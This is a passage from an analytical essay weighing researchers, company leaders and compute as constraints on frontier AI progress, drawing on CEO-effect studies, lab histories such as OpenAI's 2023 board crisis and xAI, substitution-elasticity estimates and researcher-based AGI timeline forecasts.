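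Conclusions drawn from any of these companies could be misleading, because people pick them for their fame. Suppose ten labs each lose a well-known researcher every year, and each has a 30% chance per year of releasing a disappointing model, whoever works there. In a typical year, three labs will lose a well-known researcher and then release a disappointing model. Journalists will write about those three, and the departures will look like the cause.

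OpenAI is a counterexample. Its former head of research, chief scientist and chief technology officer all left to start rival companies, and 凤凰网 calls it an incubator for the industry's founders. It still had one of the two leading models in September 2026, but it had kept recruiting throughout, and Zoph and Metz had both worked there before. Its record shows that a rich and famous lab can survive losing particular star researchers, which is much easier than managing without any.

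## What commercial leaders contribute, and how replaceable they are

OpenAI kept the same chief executive, apart from five days in November 2023, while it was losing its best-known researchers. Premise 3, that leaders are easier to find or replace than capable researchers, could be true even if every lab needs a leader, as long as a successor would do nearly as well.

### Four jobs

A commercial leader raises capital, secures chips and power, recruits researchers, and commits the company to a technical bet. Some of these four jobs are much easier to fill than others.

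Raising money for AI research used to be hard. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and Elon Musk, one of its main backers, left in 2018. As the pseudonymous writer Gwern explains in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, OpenAI had no rich parent company like DeepMind's parent, Google, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, when OpenAI had no product to sell. Few people could have raised that much without a product then. Many more could now, since Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence have each raised at least $2 billion on their founders' reputations.

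Chips and power are harder to get, because a lab needs suppliers and utilities to serve it before its rivals. But a lab's leader doesn't have to be an experienced dealmaker. Dario Amodei had never run a company before Anthropic, yet he got money and chips from Amazon and Google. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, whose parent company designs its own chips.

Recruiting is probably the executive job that scientists can most easily take over, because researchers join a lab partly to work with other researchers. Murati took about 20 people from OpenAI to her start-up on a far smaller budget than Meta's. Musk and Altman did persuade Sutskever to leave Google in 2015, though, reportedly for less money than Google offered him to stay.

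### The bet on scale

The best case for leaders comes from the fourth job, committing a company to an uncertain bet. In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times as large as its predecessor. It used the transformer, which Google had published three years earlier, and Google still employed most of the transformer's inventors. Google also had the money. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a forum post from 2020, puts the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google was spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, more than 1,000 times as much.

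Gwern thought Google lacked the conviction to pursue the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that fairly simple neural networks become steadily more intelligent as they get bigger and train on more data with more compute. By Gwern's account, Google's own research group, Google Brain, was too practical to spend heavily on such an idea, and DeepMind expected to need many separate algorithms, which it would have to invent piece by piece. Both had the hardware, budgets and people, but not "the courage of their convictions". Five months after the GPT-3 announcement, nobody else had built a model even a tenth as large.

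One reply is that OpenAI's researchers supplied the conviction. Gwern names Sutskever and Amodei, who both then worked at OpenAI, as the believers there, and quotes Sutskever as saying that conviction was the missing ingredient once data and compute were available. On this reading, OpenAI's advantage was two unusual scientists, and the episode is evidence for premise 2.

But Google also had people who saw the importance of scale early. Gwern's short list of them includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Shazeer first left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had worked on. A researcher's conviction achieves little until someone who controls the budget acts on it, as someone did at OpenAI.

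It is less clear that this took an exceptional leader. Gwern points out that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's methods, so it lost little by trying something else. Google had a profitable business to protect and no need to gamble. Another chief executive with OpenAI's small budget and with Sutskever and Amodei arguing for larger models might well have made the same choice.

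The shortage of conviction also didn't last. By 2022, as Gwern noted in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, and both DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority. GPT-3 had shown that scaling worked, so following took no special courage. Leadership was therefore plausibly the binding constraint at Google in 2020, when the company had everything else it needed, but only for a year or two. A leader's conviction matters most while the evidence is still weak, though it is also hardest to distinguish from stubbornness then.

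### What a chief executive adds

As with star researchers, the best evidence on chief executives comes from absences unrelated to how the work is going. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) uses hospital records for the heads of 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay lowered the firm's operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its usual level. People who go into hospital miss much more work than the days they spend there, which may help explain the size of the effect. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay.

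When other senior managers fell ill, the effect was about half as large. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers in America, and also found that the other managers mattered, but less than the chief executives. Because a struggling business might make its boss ill, Bennedsen and his co-authors repeated their analysis using only illnesses that doctors don't link to stress, and the result held.

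The damage was greater in fast-growing firms and in industries with highly educated staff, and AI labs fit both descriptions. But the firms didn't hire an unusual number of senior managers during these absences, so the study mostly measures what a firm loses when its boss is missing, while Premise 3 is about what it loses when somebody else takes over. The firms were also small by AI standards, with average sales of about $25 million according to *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), an earlier draft of the study that covered somewhat fewer firms.

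Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, compare individual leaders more directly. They followed just over 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two of about 600 large American companies, to see whether the same person got similar results at each. A manager in the top quarter raised the return on a company's assets by about 3%, and one in the bottom quarter lowered it by about 3%. Differences of that size would make it well worth searching for a good leader.

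Bertrand and Schoar didn't claim that the managers caused these differences, because boards choose managers to suit their plans. Later work gives more reason for caution. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found no unusual changes in company policy after chief executives left for reasons unconnected with the company's situation, but found unusually large changes after other departures. Boards that want a new strategy seem to look for someone who will carry it out. *Revisiting managerial "style"* (Jarosiewicz and Ross, 2023) repeated the original study and got weaker results. When the managers' periods at their firms were shuffled at random, the effects were generally as strong as those in the real data.

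Random data can produce an apparent leadership effect because luck rarely evens out over a few years. Suppose a firm's yearly profit depends only on luck, and two chief executives run it for five years each. One will have the better average, and the change of chief executive will seem to explain, on average, 11% of the variation in profit.

In 2014, the management scholar Markus Fitza replaced real company profits with random numbers to test the usual method of estimating how much chief executives affect profits. The method attributed 17.7% of the variation in the real profits to chief executives, but also 13.3% of the variation in the random numbers. He concluded that only 4 or 5% could clearly be distinguished from chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, replied with a statistical method better suited to data in which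 executives are grouped within firms and firms within industries. It attributed about 22% of the variation in real profits to chief executives, and 0.1% of the variation in random numbers.

These tests don't settle the question, because their random numbers were independent from one year to the next, and real luck can last. An airline boss who takes over at the start of a long fall in the oil price will look talented for years. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, argues that with more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leaders almost disappears whichever method one uses. Anyone who was running an AI company when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 has had this kind of luck, because investors have been eager to fund the whole industry ever since.

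A leader can also be important and harmful. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) measured how share prices reacted when chief executives died. It concluded that chief executives matter but that many of them reduce the value of their companies, and that the deaths of old ones tend to raise it. If so, plenty of companies could gain by changing their leader, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good replacements are very rare. The fit between leader and company matters as well. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* distinguishes chief executives who hold large, high-level meetings across the company from those who deal with individual departments. Firms that hired the first kind did better after three years, but the paper's explanation is that too many firms had the wrong kind for their needs, not that one kind was better everywhere.

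### When founders die

Founders are harder to replace than hired executives, at least early on. Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs who died after starting a company. After the founder's death, small start-ups often closed, while larger ones mostly survived but with sales about 60% lower on average.

Part of that loss might come from the disruption that any leader's sudden death causes. Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* explains that Becker and Hvide therefore compared firms whose founding chief executive had died with firms whose hired chief executive had died. The firms that lost founders suffered much more, so disruption can't explain all of the loss.

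"Larger" here can mean as few as five employees. Becker and Hvide's earlier draft, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, studied 205 majority owners who had died. The effects were strong in firms with five to eight employees, the second-largest fifth of the sample, and these firms showed no sign of recovery after four or five years. Becker and Hvide found no effect in the largest fifth, but those firms varied so much that they could have missed one. The draft also cites a study of 53 listed American companies whose senior managers died. Share prices fell on average after a chief executive's death, but rose if the chief executive had also founded the company.

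A founder may therefore be nearly irreplaceable while a company is small and much easier to replace once it is large. OpenAI had roughly 100 employees when it began to bet on scale, and it has thousands now. Losing Altman in 2019 could have ended the company. The Norwegian evidence gives little reason to think that losing him would end it today, but that evidence comes from firms so much smaller than OpenAI that it can't rule this out.

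### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Murati replaced him for two days, and then the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Reuters reported that the board had also approached Amodei about taking the job and merging Anthropic with OpenAI, and that he had declined.

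By then Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned and brought him back. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed too. Altman was back in charge by 22 November.

OpenAI's board easily found people to take the title of chief executive, but none whom the staff would accept instead of Altman. Some of his hold over the company was probably personal, since he had hired many of these people or raised the money that paid them. Employees also had a financial reason to want him back. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they had reason to fear that the deal would collapse without him.

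The staff had power because the board couldn't replace them. A company that could easily hire 700 people of the same quality would have let them go, so the episode fits premise 2 at least as well as it contradicts premise 3. But the staff also depended on Microsoft, whose money and chips made their threat believable because they could be back at work within weeks. Without Microsoft's offer, many would have had to choose between staying at OpenAI and scattering among its rivals.

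Five days is too short to show how a change of leader affects research. The board also did not plan a succession, prepare the staff or explain itself well. A company that replaced its chief executive slowly, with its senior researchers' agreement, might lose very little, but no independent frontier lab of OpenAI's size has tried this yet.

### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven researchers and engineers, many of whom had worked at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI. The company says it built its first large data centre, Colossus in Memphis, in 122 days, and then took another 92 to double it from 100,000 chips to 200,000. It saved time by generating electricity on site with gas turbines, some of which had no permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center. In July 2025, two years after Musk announced the company, Artificial Analysis ranked xAI's Grok 4 the best model in the world.

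Very few people could have done what Musk did with xAI. He had his own fortune, investors who had made money with him before, engineers who had built factories quickly, and a greater tolerance for legal risk than most executives. xAI is a strong example for the view that leaders are the binding constraint, because the researchers he hired already worked at companies with plenty of chips, and Musk was the one who added another frontier lab.

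The company has not stayed in front. By February 2026, at least half of its twelve founders had left. Musk merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, that month, which gave it a richer parent company. It didn't lack electricity. In September, Epoch AI ranked the company's second site, Colossus 2, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. But when the company released Grok 4.6 in August, it claimed only to match OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as 9to5Mac reported in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). Both rivals released newer models within a month.

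Musk's failure to keep a lasting team of researchers doesn't quite explain why xAI lost its lead. OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 in August 2025, when most of xAI's founders were still there, and the founders who left did so for different reasons (Greg Yang stepped back because he had Lyme disease). This suggests that a leader like Musk can bring a new lab to the frontier very quickly, but that keeping it ahead takes something else. That may be researchers, or the kind of management that persuades them to stay. If it is management, Musk relieved one shortage but helped to cause another, of researchers.

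### Scientists in charge

Several heads of leading labs are both researchers and commercial leaders. Amodei trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience and shared the Nobel Prize with Jumper for AlphaFold. Liang Wenfeng studied engineering, financed DeepSeek with money he made from a hedge fund that traded using machine learning, and is listed as an author on the company's papers.

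Their careers support premise 3 in one respect. If scientists can learn to run companies, a field that is short of leaders can find more among its researchers. Established executives hardly ever become leading AI researchers, and it is difficult to name one who has. Leaders would then be easier to replace than researchers, even if there were fewer of them.

However, when a scientist becomes a chief executive, the field loses some of that person's research time. Scientists who turned out to be bad at running companies also get little attention. People who are excellent at both research and running a company may be rarer than people who are excellent at either, so Amodei could be harder to replace than Altman or Sutskever.

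Recent start-ups suggest that investors don't consider this a serious obstacle. Safe Superintelligence began with Daniel Gross, an investor and entrepreneur, as chief executive. When he left for Meta in 2025, Sutskever took over the job. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded and runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is executive chairman of AMI Labs in Paris, while Alexandre LeBrun, who had already founded several companies, is its chief executive. AMI Labs and Ineffable each raised about $1 billion in 2026.

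Hiring a manager is evidence of a serious shortage of commercial skill only if it costs the lab a lot. LeCun seems to have found an experienced chief executive before AMI Labs raised its first large round, which suggests that a scientist as famous as he is can recruit such people.

Both companies are also betting against the dominant approach, much as OpenAI did in 2019. LeCun wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves, because he thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Silver wants systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human data. Both ideas came from scientists who believed in them, and investors funded them within months. If Google's problem in 2020 was that nobody with a budget would back an unfashionable idea, that problem is much smaller now, at least when a famous scientist is proposing the idea.

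### Two labs or eight

If new leaders are so easy to find, the field could end up with too many of them. Suppose there are 8,000 researchers, split equally between two labs along with all the chips. The labs keep their methods secret, so the frontier moves at the pace of the better lab, and λ, the returns to headcount, is 0.5. Six new leaders then found labs of their own, and the same researchers and chips spread out equally over all eight. Each lab now has 1,000 researchers instead of 4,000, and its pace is

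(1,000/4,000)^0.5 = 0.5

times what it was. The frontier moves half as fast, although every researcher is still at work and there are four times as many leaders. In this example, the shadow price of an extra leader is below zero.

Real start-ups are much smaller than that. If each of the six took only 100 people, the two original labs would keep 3,700 each and slow down by about 4%. The loss would be greater if those 600 included the people who chose everyone else's experiments.

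The result depends heavily on secrecy. If all eight labs published their methods and each discovered different things, their combined progress would be 8 × 0.5, or 4, twice the original pair's 2, because small groups waste less effort on duplication. In practice, labs keep many methods secret and rediscover each other's results, so the field would move at somewhere between half and twice its old pace.

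More labs can also try more varied ideas. Suppose each lab pursues a different approach, and each approach has an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 36% with two labs and 83% with eight. That increase may make half the pace worthwhile if nobody knows which direction is correct, but not if all eight labs are training similar language models.

Competition may push the older labs to do more with the researchers they have. Google had hesitated for years over large language models, but within six months of ChatGPT's release it had merged Google Brain with DeepMind and released its own chatbot. Start-ups had hired people away from Google, the field's largest lab, but they still sped up the field if the urgency they created helped Google more than those departures hurt it.

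New leaders also bring new money, which can draw in people who would otherwise have worked in universities, finance or other parts of the software industry. In the example, if the six founders' money doubled both the number of researchers, to 16,000, and the supply of chips, each lab would work at 71% of the original pace. Returning to the original pace would take 32,000 researchers and four times the original number of chips, and investors can't buy that many chips quickly if the chip factories are already full.

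## Whether compute is the tighter limit

A shortage of chips would slow down a lab even if its researchers and leader were excellent. Some people, including Oliver Sourbut, think the real limit is the computing power needed to test ideas, rather than scientists or executives.

### Why ideas need chips

Researchers have to test most new training methods by training a model. Small models take less compute to train, but tests on them can be misleading. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. The method works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2, so a lab that tried it only on small models might have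 dropped it.

Labs spend most of their research compute before the final training run begins. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only 9.6% of that went to the final training of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released.

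Suppose a lab's final training run uses 50,000 chips for three months, and a convincing test of an idea needs 1% of that compute, or 1,500 chips for a month. If the lab sets aside 30,000 chips for experiments, it can run 20 such tests a month. If each of its 100 researchers has one idea a month that deserves a test, the backlog grows by 80 ideas a month, and hiring 50 more researchers only makes it grow faster.

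Buying more chips may not shorten it either. If the next model needs five times as much compute and the lab triples its chips for experiments, each test needs 7,500 chips for a month and the lab can run only 12. Across the field, the compute used per model may also have grown faster than the supply of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

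All this depends on the assumption that a convincing test needs a fixed fraction of the final run's compute. If researchers can learn the same thing from ever smaller experiments, the queue gets shorter without new chips.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from labs' choices how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

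Their method depends on compute getting cheaper relative to people. A company that wants to keep its costs down will respond by giving each worker more compute, and the size of the response reveals σ, the elasticity of substitution:

compute per worker = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a lab will give each worker about three times as much compute when σ is 0.5, ten times as much when σ is 1, and a hundred times as much when σ is 2.

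In the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model, compute means computing power. Its price fell steeply, yet labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which makes sense if they could use cheap compute in place of people. Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2.58, which means that one can easily replace the other.

The second version counts the experiments near full scale that a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. Because training runs grew so quickly, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as people do when something essential becomes more expensive. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. While σ can't be negative in the model, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which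 would mean fixed proportions.

Even with a generous allowance for errors in the data, the first estimate is clearly above 1 and the second clearly below it, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Whitfill and Wu see a reason to favour each version. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. This favours the second version, unless both are wrong.

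The second version depends heavily on The Information's report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run has never changed. Research compute also can't vary once they hold training compute constant, so their estimate depends entirely on how the number of staff changed with prices.

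Denain and Wu's figures look very different, implying that OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research and development for every dollar it spent on final training in 2024. The Information may have counted many trial runs as training. An error of the same size every year wouldn't affect the estimates, because the method uses only changes over time, but a ratio that shifted as labs grew could make both estimates wrong.

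Readers of an early draft found other problems. One calculated that the public data on models implied that OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute in 2024, when it had actually spent at least $1 billion. Another doubted that labs can buy whatever they want at a fixed price, since hiring gets harder for a company that is growing very fast and the biggest buyers of chips may get discounts. A third objection was that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so useful compute has fallen in price faster than chips have. Correcting for this would probably move the first estimate closer to 1, but not below it, and would leave the second estimate unchanged.

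The staff figures include people who do no research, and much of the wage data comes from job adverts and salary websites. The model also leaves out differences in ability, so it can't show whether one excellent researcher saves more compute than two ordinary ones.

In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues described the findings as inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that paper, so they seem to agree. Some newer work does not address the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems taking over research tasks but leaves out the compute needed for experiments, though it notes that this need could slow progress.

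### How high the ceiling might be

Even if the second estimate is closer to the truth, a lab could gain a lot from extra researchers before compute stopped it. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's research note on compute bottlenecks, works through the case in which ρ is −0.2, or σ about 0.83. With compute fixed and the two inputs weighted equally, the CES formula becomes

pace = (½ + ½ × L^−0.2)^−5

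where L is research labour as a multiple of today's. As L grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks to nothing, which leaves (½)^−5, the 32-fold limit mentioned earlier.

Estimates from other industries mostly imply a lower ceiling. Davidson reports that economists' values of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the increase to between about 2-fold and 100-fold. An estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing gives a limit of about 6-fold.

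He doubts that the limit for AI is so low. Economists usually estimate these numbers from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, and applying them to a millionfold increase in labour is a huge extrapolation. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. He argues that unlimited superhuman researchers using today's chips could design much better experiments, stop failing ones early and speed up every part of the software. He finds a limit below 10 implausible and even one below 30 rather unlikely, so he thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0.

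Davidson acknowledges that his judgement about what such researchers could do is informed guesswork, and a sceptic can disagree. His more concrete argument is that compute matters because experiments require it, and better algorithms reduce the amount each experiment needs. A lab that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many tests on models of the same ability. In his scenario, therefore, both inputs grow even if the lab never buys another chip.

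A sceptic would say that only experiments near full scale count, and that the compute these need won't fall if the largest models keep growing. Davidson answers that the world can run far fewer of them than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. This reply is good but not decisive, because the leading labs' spending also rose enormously over those years, so each may have run as many large experiments as before even as the field's total fell.

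The history of the field also counts against low values of σ, at least if the input is raw computing power. Since AlexNet in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown perhaps a hundred-millionfold, and the number of people doing frontier research perhaps a few thousandfold. If the two were strong complements, chips would now be so plentiful relative to people that extra ones would be almost worthless, yet labs still compete for them. This argument doesn't work if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has not grown in the same way.

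### Nine hundred times the labour

In interviews held in March 2024 and published a year later, Forethought asked five researchers to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as the employee. That would multiply research labour by 900, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would then be the main obstacle.

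Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from about 2-fold (ten years of progress in four or five years) to 20-fold (60 years of progress in three). The table shows the CES formula's results for 900 times the labour, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| σ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
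| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
| 1.00 | 30 times | none |

The researchers' range covers almost the whole table, so their answers hardly narrow down σ. The answers would fit even higher values of σ if the returns to headcount, λ, are low, because 30 copies of everyone would then get in each other's way.

The five disagreed most about how far good researchers can stretch a fixed supply of chips. One thought bug-free experiments would run 5% faster, while two others said two to five times faster. Their estimates of the gain from dividing people and chips better between projects ranged from 5% to as much as a hundredfold. One who expected large gains said that executives can be an information bottleneck and that parts of a company may do work of doubtful value. If that is right, some of the apparent shortage of chips comes from poor management.

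Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional contacts, and warns that they probably represent people who expect fast progress. A larger problem for this question is that almost anything would become scarce if research labour grew 900-fold. In the earlier worked example, researchers stopped being the tightest constraint after a fourfold increase. The interviews are therefore more informative about a future with automated researchers than about a lab's choices in 2026. The exception is one interviewee's remark that labs already had a backlog of experiments.

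An older survey found nearly the opposite. For *The Main Resource is the Human*, published in April 2023, CSET asked more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies what their work needed. More of them named talent than compute as important to their projects' success, as a limit on which projects they could take on, and as a priority for extra money.

The survey is good evidence about the AI field in the early 2020s but weak evidence about frontier labs now. Most of the researchers surveyed had never trained a frontier model, and people who work on small problems can easily have all the chips they need. Frontier labs' spending on compute has grown many times over since the survey. Respondents could also have taken "talent" to mean any qualified colleague, a much broader group than the capable researchers in premise 2.

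Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better survey, in which managers at the labs would be asked how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice both. These questions match the definition of the binding constraint almost exactly, except that they leave out leaders. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer an experiment in which labs gave teams random amounts of staff and compute, but they accept that it would be expensive.

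### What labs spend

Labs spend more on research compute than on people. Epoch AI compiled figures for three companies in 2025:

| Company and period | Compute for research and training | Staff | Compute for serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, first nine months | $142 million | $48 million | $38 million |
| Z.ai, first half | $183 million | $72 million | $9 million |

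Research compute cost at least 1.4 times as much as staff at Anthropic and about three times as much at MiniMax. The staff totals include people who do no research, and Anthropic's also includes other costs. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its own projections, and the Chinese companies' figures come from their share-listing documents.

Under certain conditions, these shares would directly indicate which input is the tighter constraint. Cunningham and colleagues show that an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity if a lab can buy as much of each input as it likes at a fixed price and spends its money as well as possible. For an input that takes 60% of the budget, each extra 1% would then raise research effort by 0.6%. If this weren't true, the lab could do better by moving money from one input to the other. By this reasoning, compute is the tighter constraint at all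 three companies.

Davidson's equal weights would then overstate researchers' contribution. If ρ is −0.2 and the weights are based on spending instead, the limit on progress falls from 32-fold to below 15-fold with Anthropic's figures, and to about 4-fold with MiniMax's.

But labs can't hire as many excellent researchers as they want. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on researchers. If it can buy both freely, 1% more compute raises research effort by 0.75% and 1% more researchers raises it by 0.25%. Now suppose the lab can't find any more researchers of the quality it wants, and one more would be worth five times the salary. Its current researchers are then worth $10 billion to it at the margin. With the same budget, 1% more researchers would now raise research effort by 0.63%, and 1% more compute would raise it by only 0.38%.

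Rationed chips would distort the comparison in the other direction, because the lab's spending would understate what more of them would be worth.

A reader of Whitfill and Wu's draft guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. If so, the company's spending is badly mismatched to what each input adds. Either it is making an expensive mistake, or good researchers are hard to hire at what it pays. The numbers are only guesses, but people who stress talent would expect the second explanation.

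Budget shares are even less informative about how much leaders contribute. Amodei's reported pay of $18 million was about 0.2% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, but that share doesn't measure how much his decisions contributed to its progress. A company has one chief executive and can't buy slightly more of that input, as it can with compute. Budget shares also reflect what managers believe an input will add, and those beliefs could be wrong.

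### Gains that appear only at scale

If improved methods work equally well on small and large models, researchers can find them with few chips. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, calls this a crux of the debate over whether AI could improve rapidly through better software alone.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimated how quickly *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, has become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that the estimated gain was about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. Over five years, that compounds to about 8-fold for small models and nearly 100-fold at the frontier.

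Cunningham and colleagues illustrate why this matters with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a model's capability is 100 when the quality of its algorithms is 100 and its training compute is 10. If researchers improve the algorithms tenfold, capability stays at 100 because the lab lacks the compute to benefit from them. Doubling the compute then raises capability to 400. Under these conditions, even brilliant researchers could invent methods for years without visible effect until somebody bought more chips.

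In February 2026 Epoch AI suggested that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from scaling up a few inventions that work better with more compute. If so, estimates of algorithmic progress overstate researchers' contribution by including some gains that came from larger budgets, which weakens premise 1. But someone still had to make those inventions, and without them the extra chips would have achieved much less. Epoch AI also suggested that most progress in software may be progress in the quality of training data, which depends partly on careful filtering and on paying for better examples.

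The results of Gundlach and colleagues could also reflect labs' expectation of having far more compute every year, which led their researchers to look for methods that would work well on large models. If the supply of chips had stopped growing, the same people might have looked for methods that get better performance from small ones, and perhaps found them. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. If it is right, compute is a less rigid limit than past gains suggest, but it is hard to test while labs keep buying chips.

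### Chips and money

If compute is the tighter limit, the ability to raise money becomes more valuable, at least to an individual lab. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

A lab that has the money can still find chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. Revenue and investment have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world total, which has increased their shares. When frontier labs buy chips that would otherwise have gone to other users, the frontier as a whole gains compute. Once the leading labs have most of the chips,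 a chief executive who secures more will mainly be taking them from a rival, as with star researchers.

A lab can learn from competitors instead of raising more money, but that is probably not enough. Copying methods that others have already tested lets a lab skip some experiments. MiniMax's larger share of spending on final runs is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because a new training run takes months, during which the leaders move further ahead.

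SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, which suggests that chips alone aren't enough to build advanced AI. If compute were the tightest constraint on its own AI work, SpaceX would have good reason to keep those chips. It may need the income, but the arrangement also fits the idea that its rivals' researchers can get more out of the chips.

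This changes the previous section's conclusion about fundraising. Famous scientists can raise billions, but the $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab raised would pay for about two weeks of compute at OpenAI's planned rate of spending. Far fewer people have shown they can raise enough to keep a lab running at that scale, and the best-known of them, Altman, Amodei and Musk, are all chief executives.

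## Forecasts based on the number of researchers

Several forecasts of advanced AI depend on how many researchers there are, how able they are or where they work. Forecasters focus on researchers because outsiders can count them from papers, job titles and university records, but can rarely tell how good a lab's leaders are or how long its experiments wait for chips. All of these forecasts depend on an assumption about what limits progress, which the forecasters don't always state.

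### Researcher-years as attempts

Four years before his note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked when to expect AGI if all you knew was how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had succeeded yet. He treats each unit of effort as a trial that might have produced AGI. Every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is, so each failure is a reason to lower the estimate. If p is the chance of success on the first trial, the chance on the next one after n failures is

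1/(1/p + n)

Suppose each trial is a calendar year and p is 1/300, Davidson's central estimate. After 64 failed years up to 2020, the chance of success in 2021 falls to 1 in 364. The chance of success at some point in the 16 years from 2021 to the end of 2036 is 4.2%.

The result depends heavily on p. The formula generalises a rule of the mathematician Laplace, who in effect set p at one half. For AI, that would have meant a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. Davidson chose much lower values by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, and his preferred range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 gives forecasts from 1.5% to 9%. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer from Epoch AI, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a first trial, let alone give it a probability. Davidson partly answers this by picking p so that the chance of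 success over several decades looks reasonable, after which it hardly matters whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But he admits that the choice of p is highly subjective.

Counting each calendar year as a trial leaves out how many people are working on AI. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He assumes that progress gets harder as a field advances, so going from 10,000 researcher-years to 10,100 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000.

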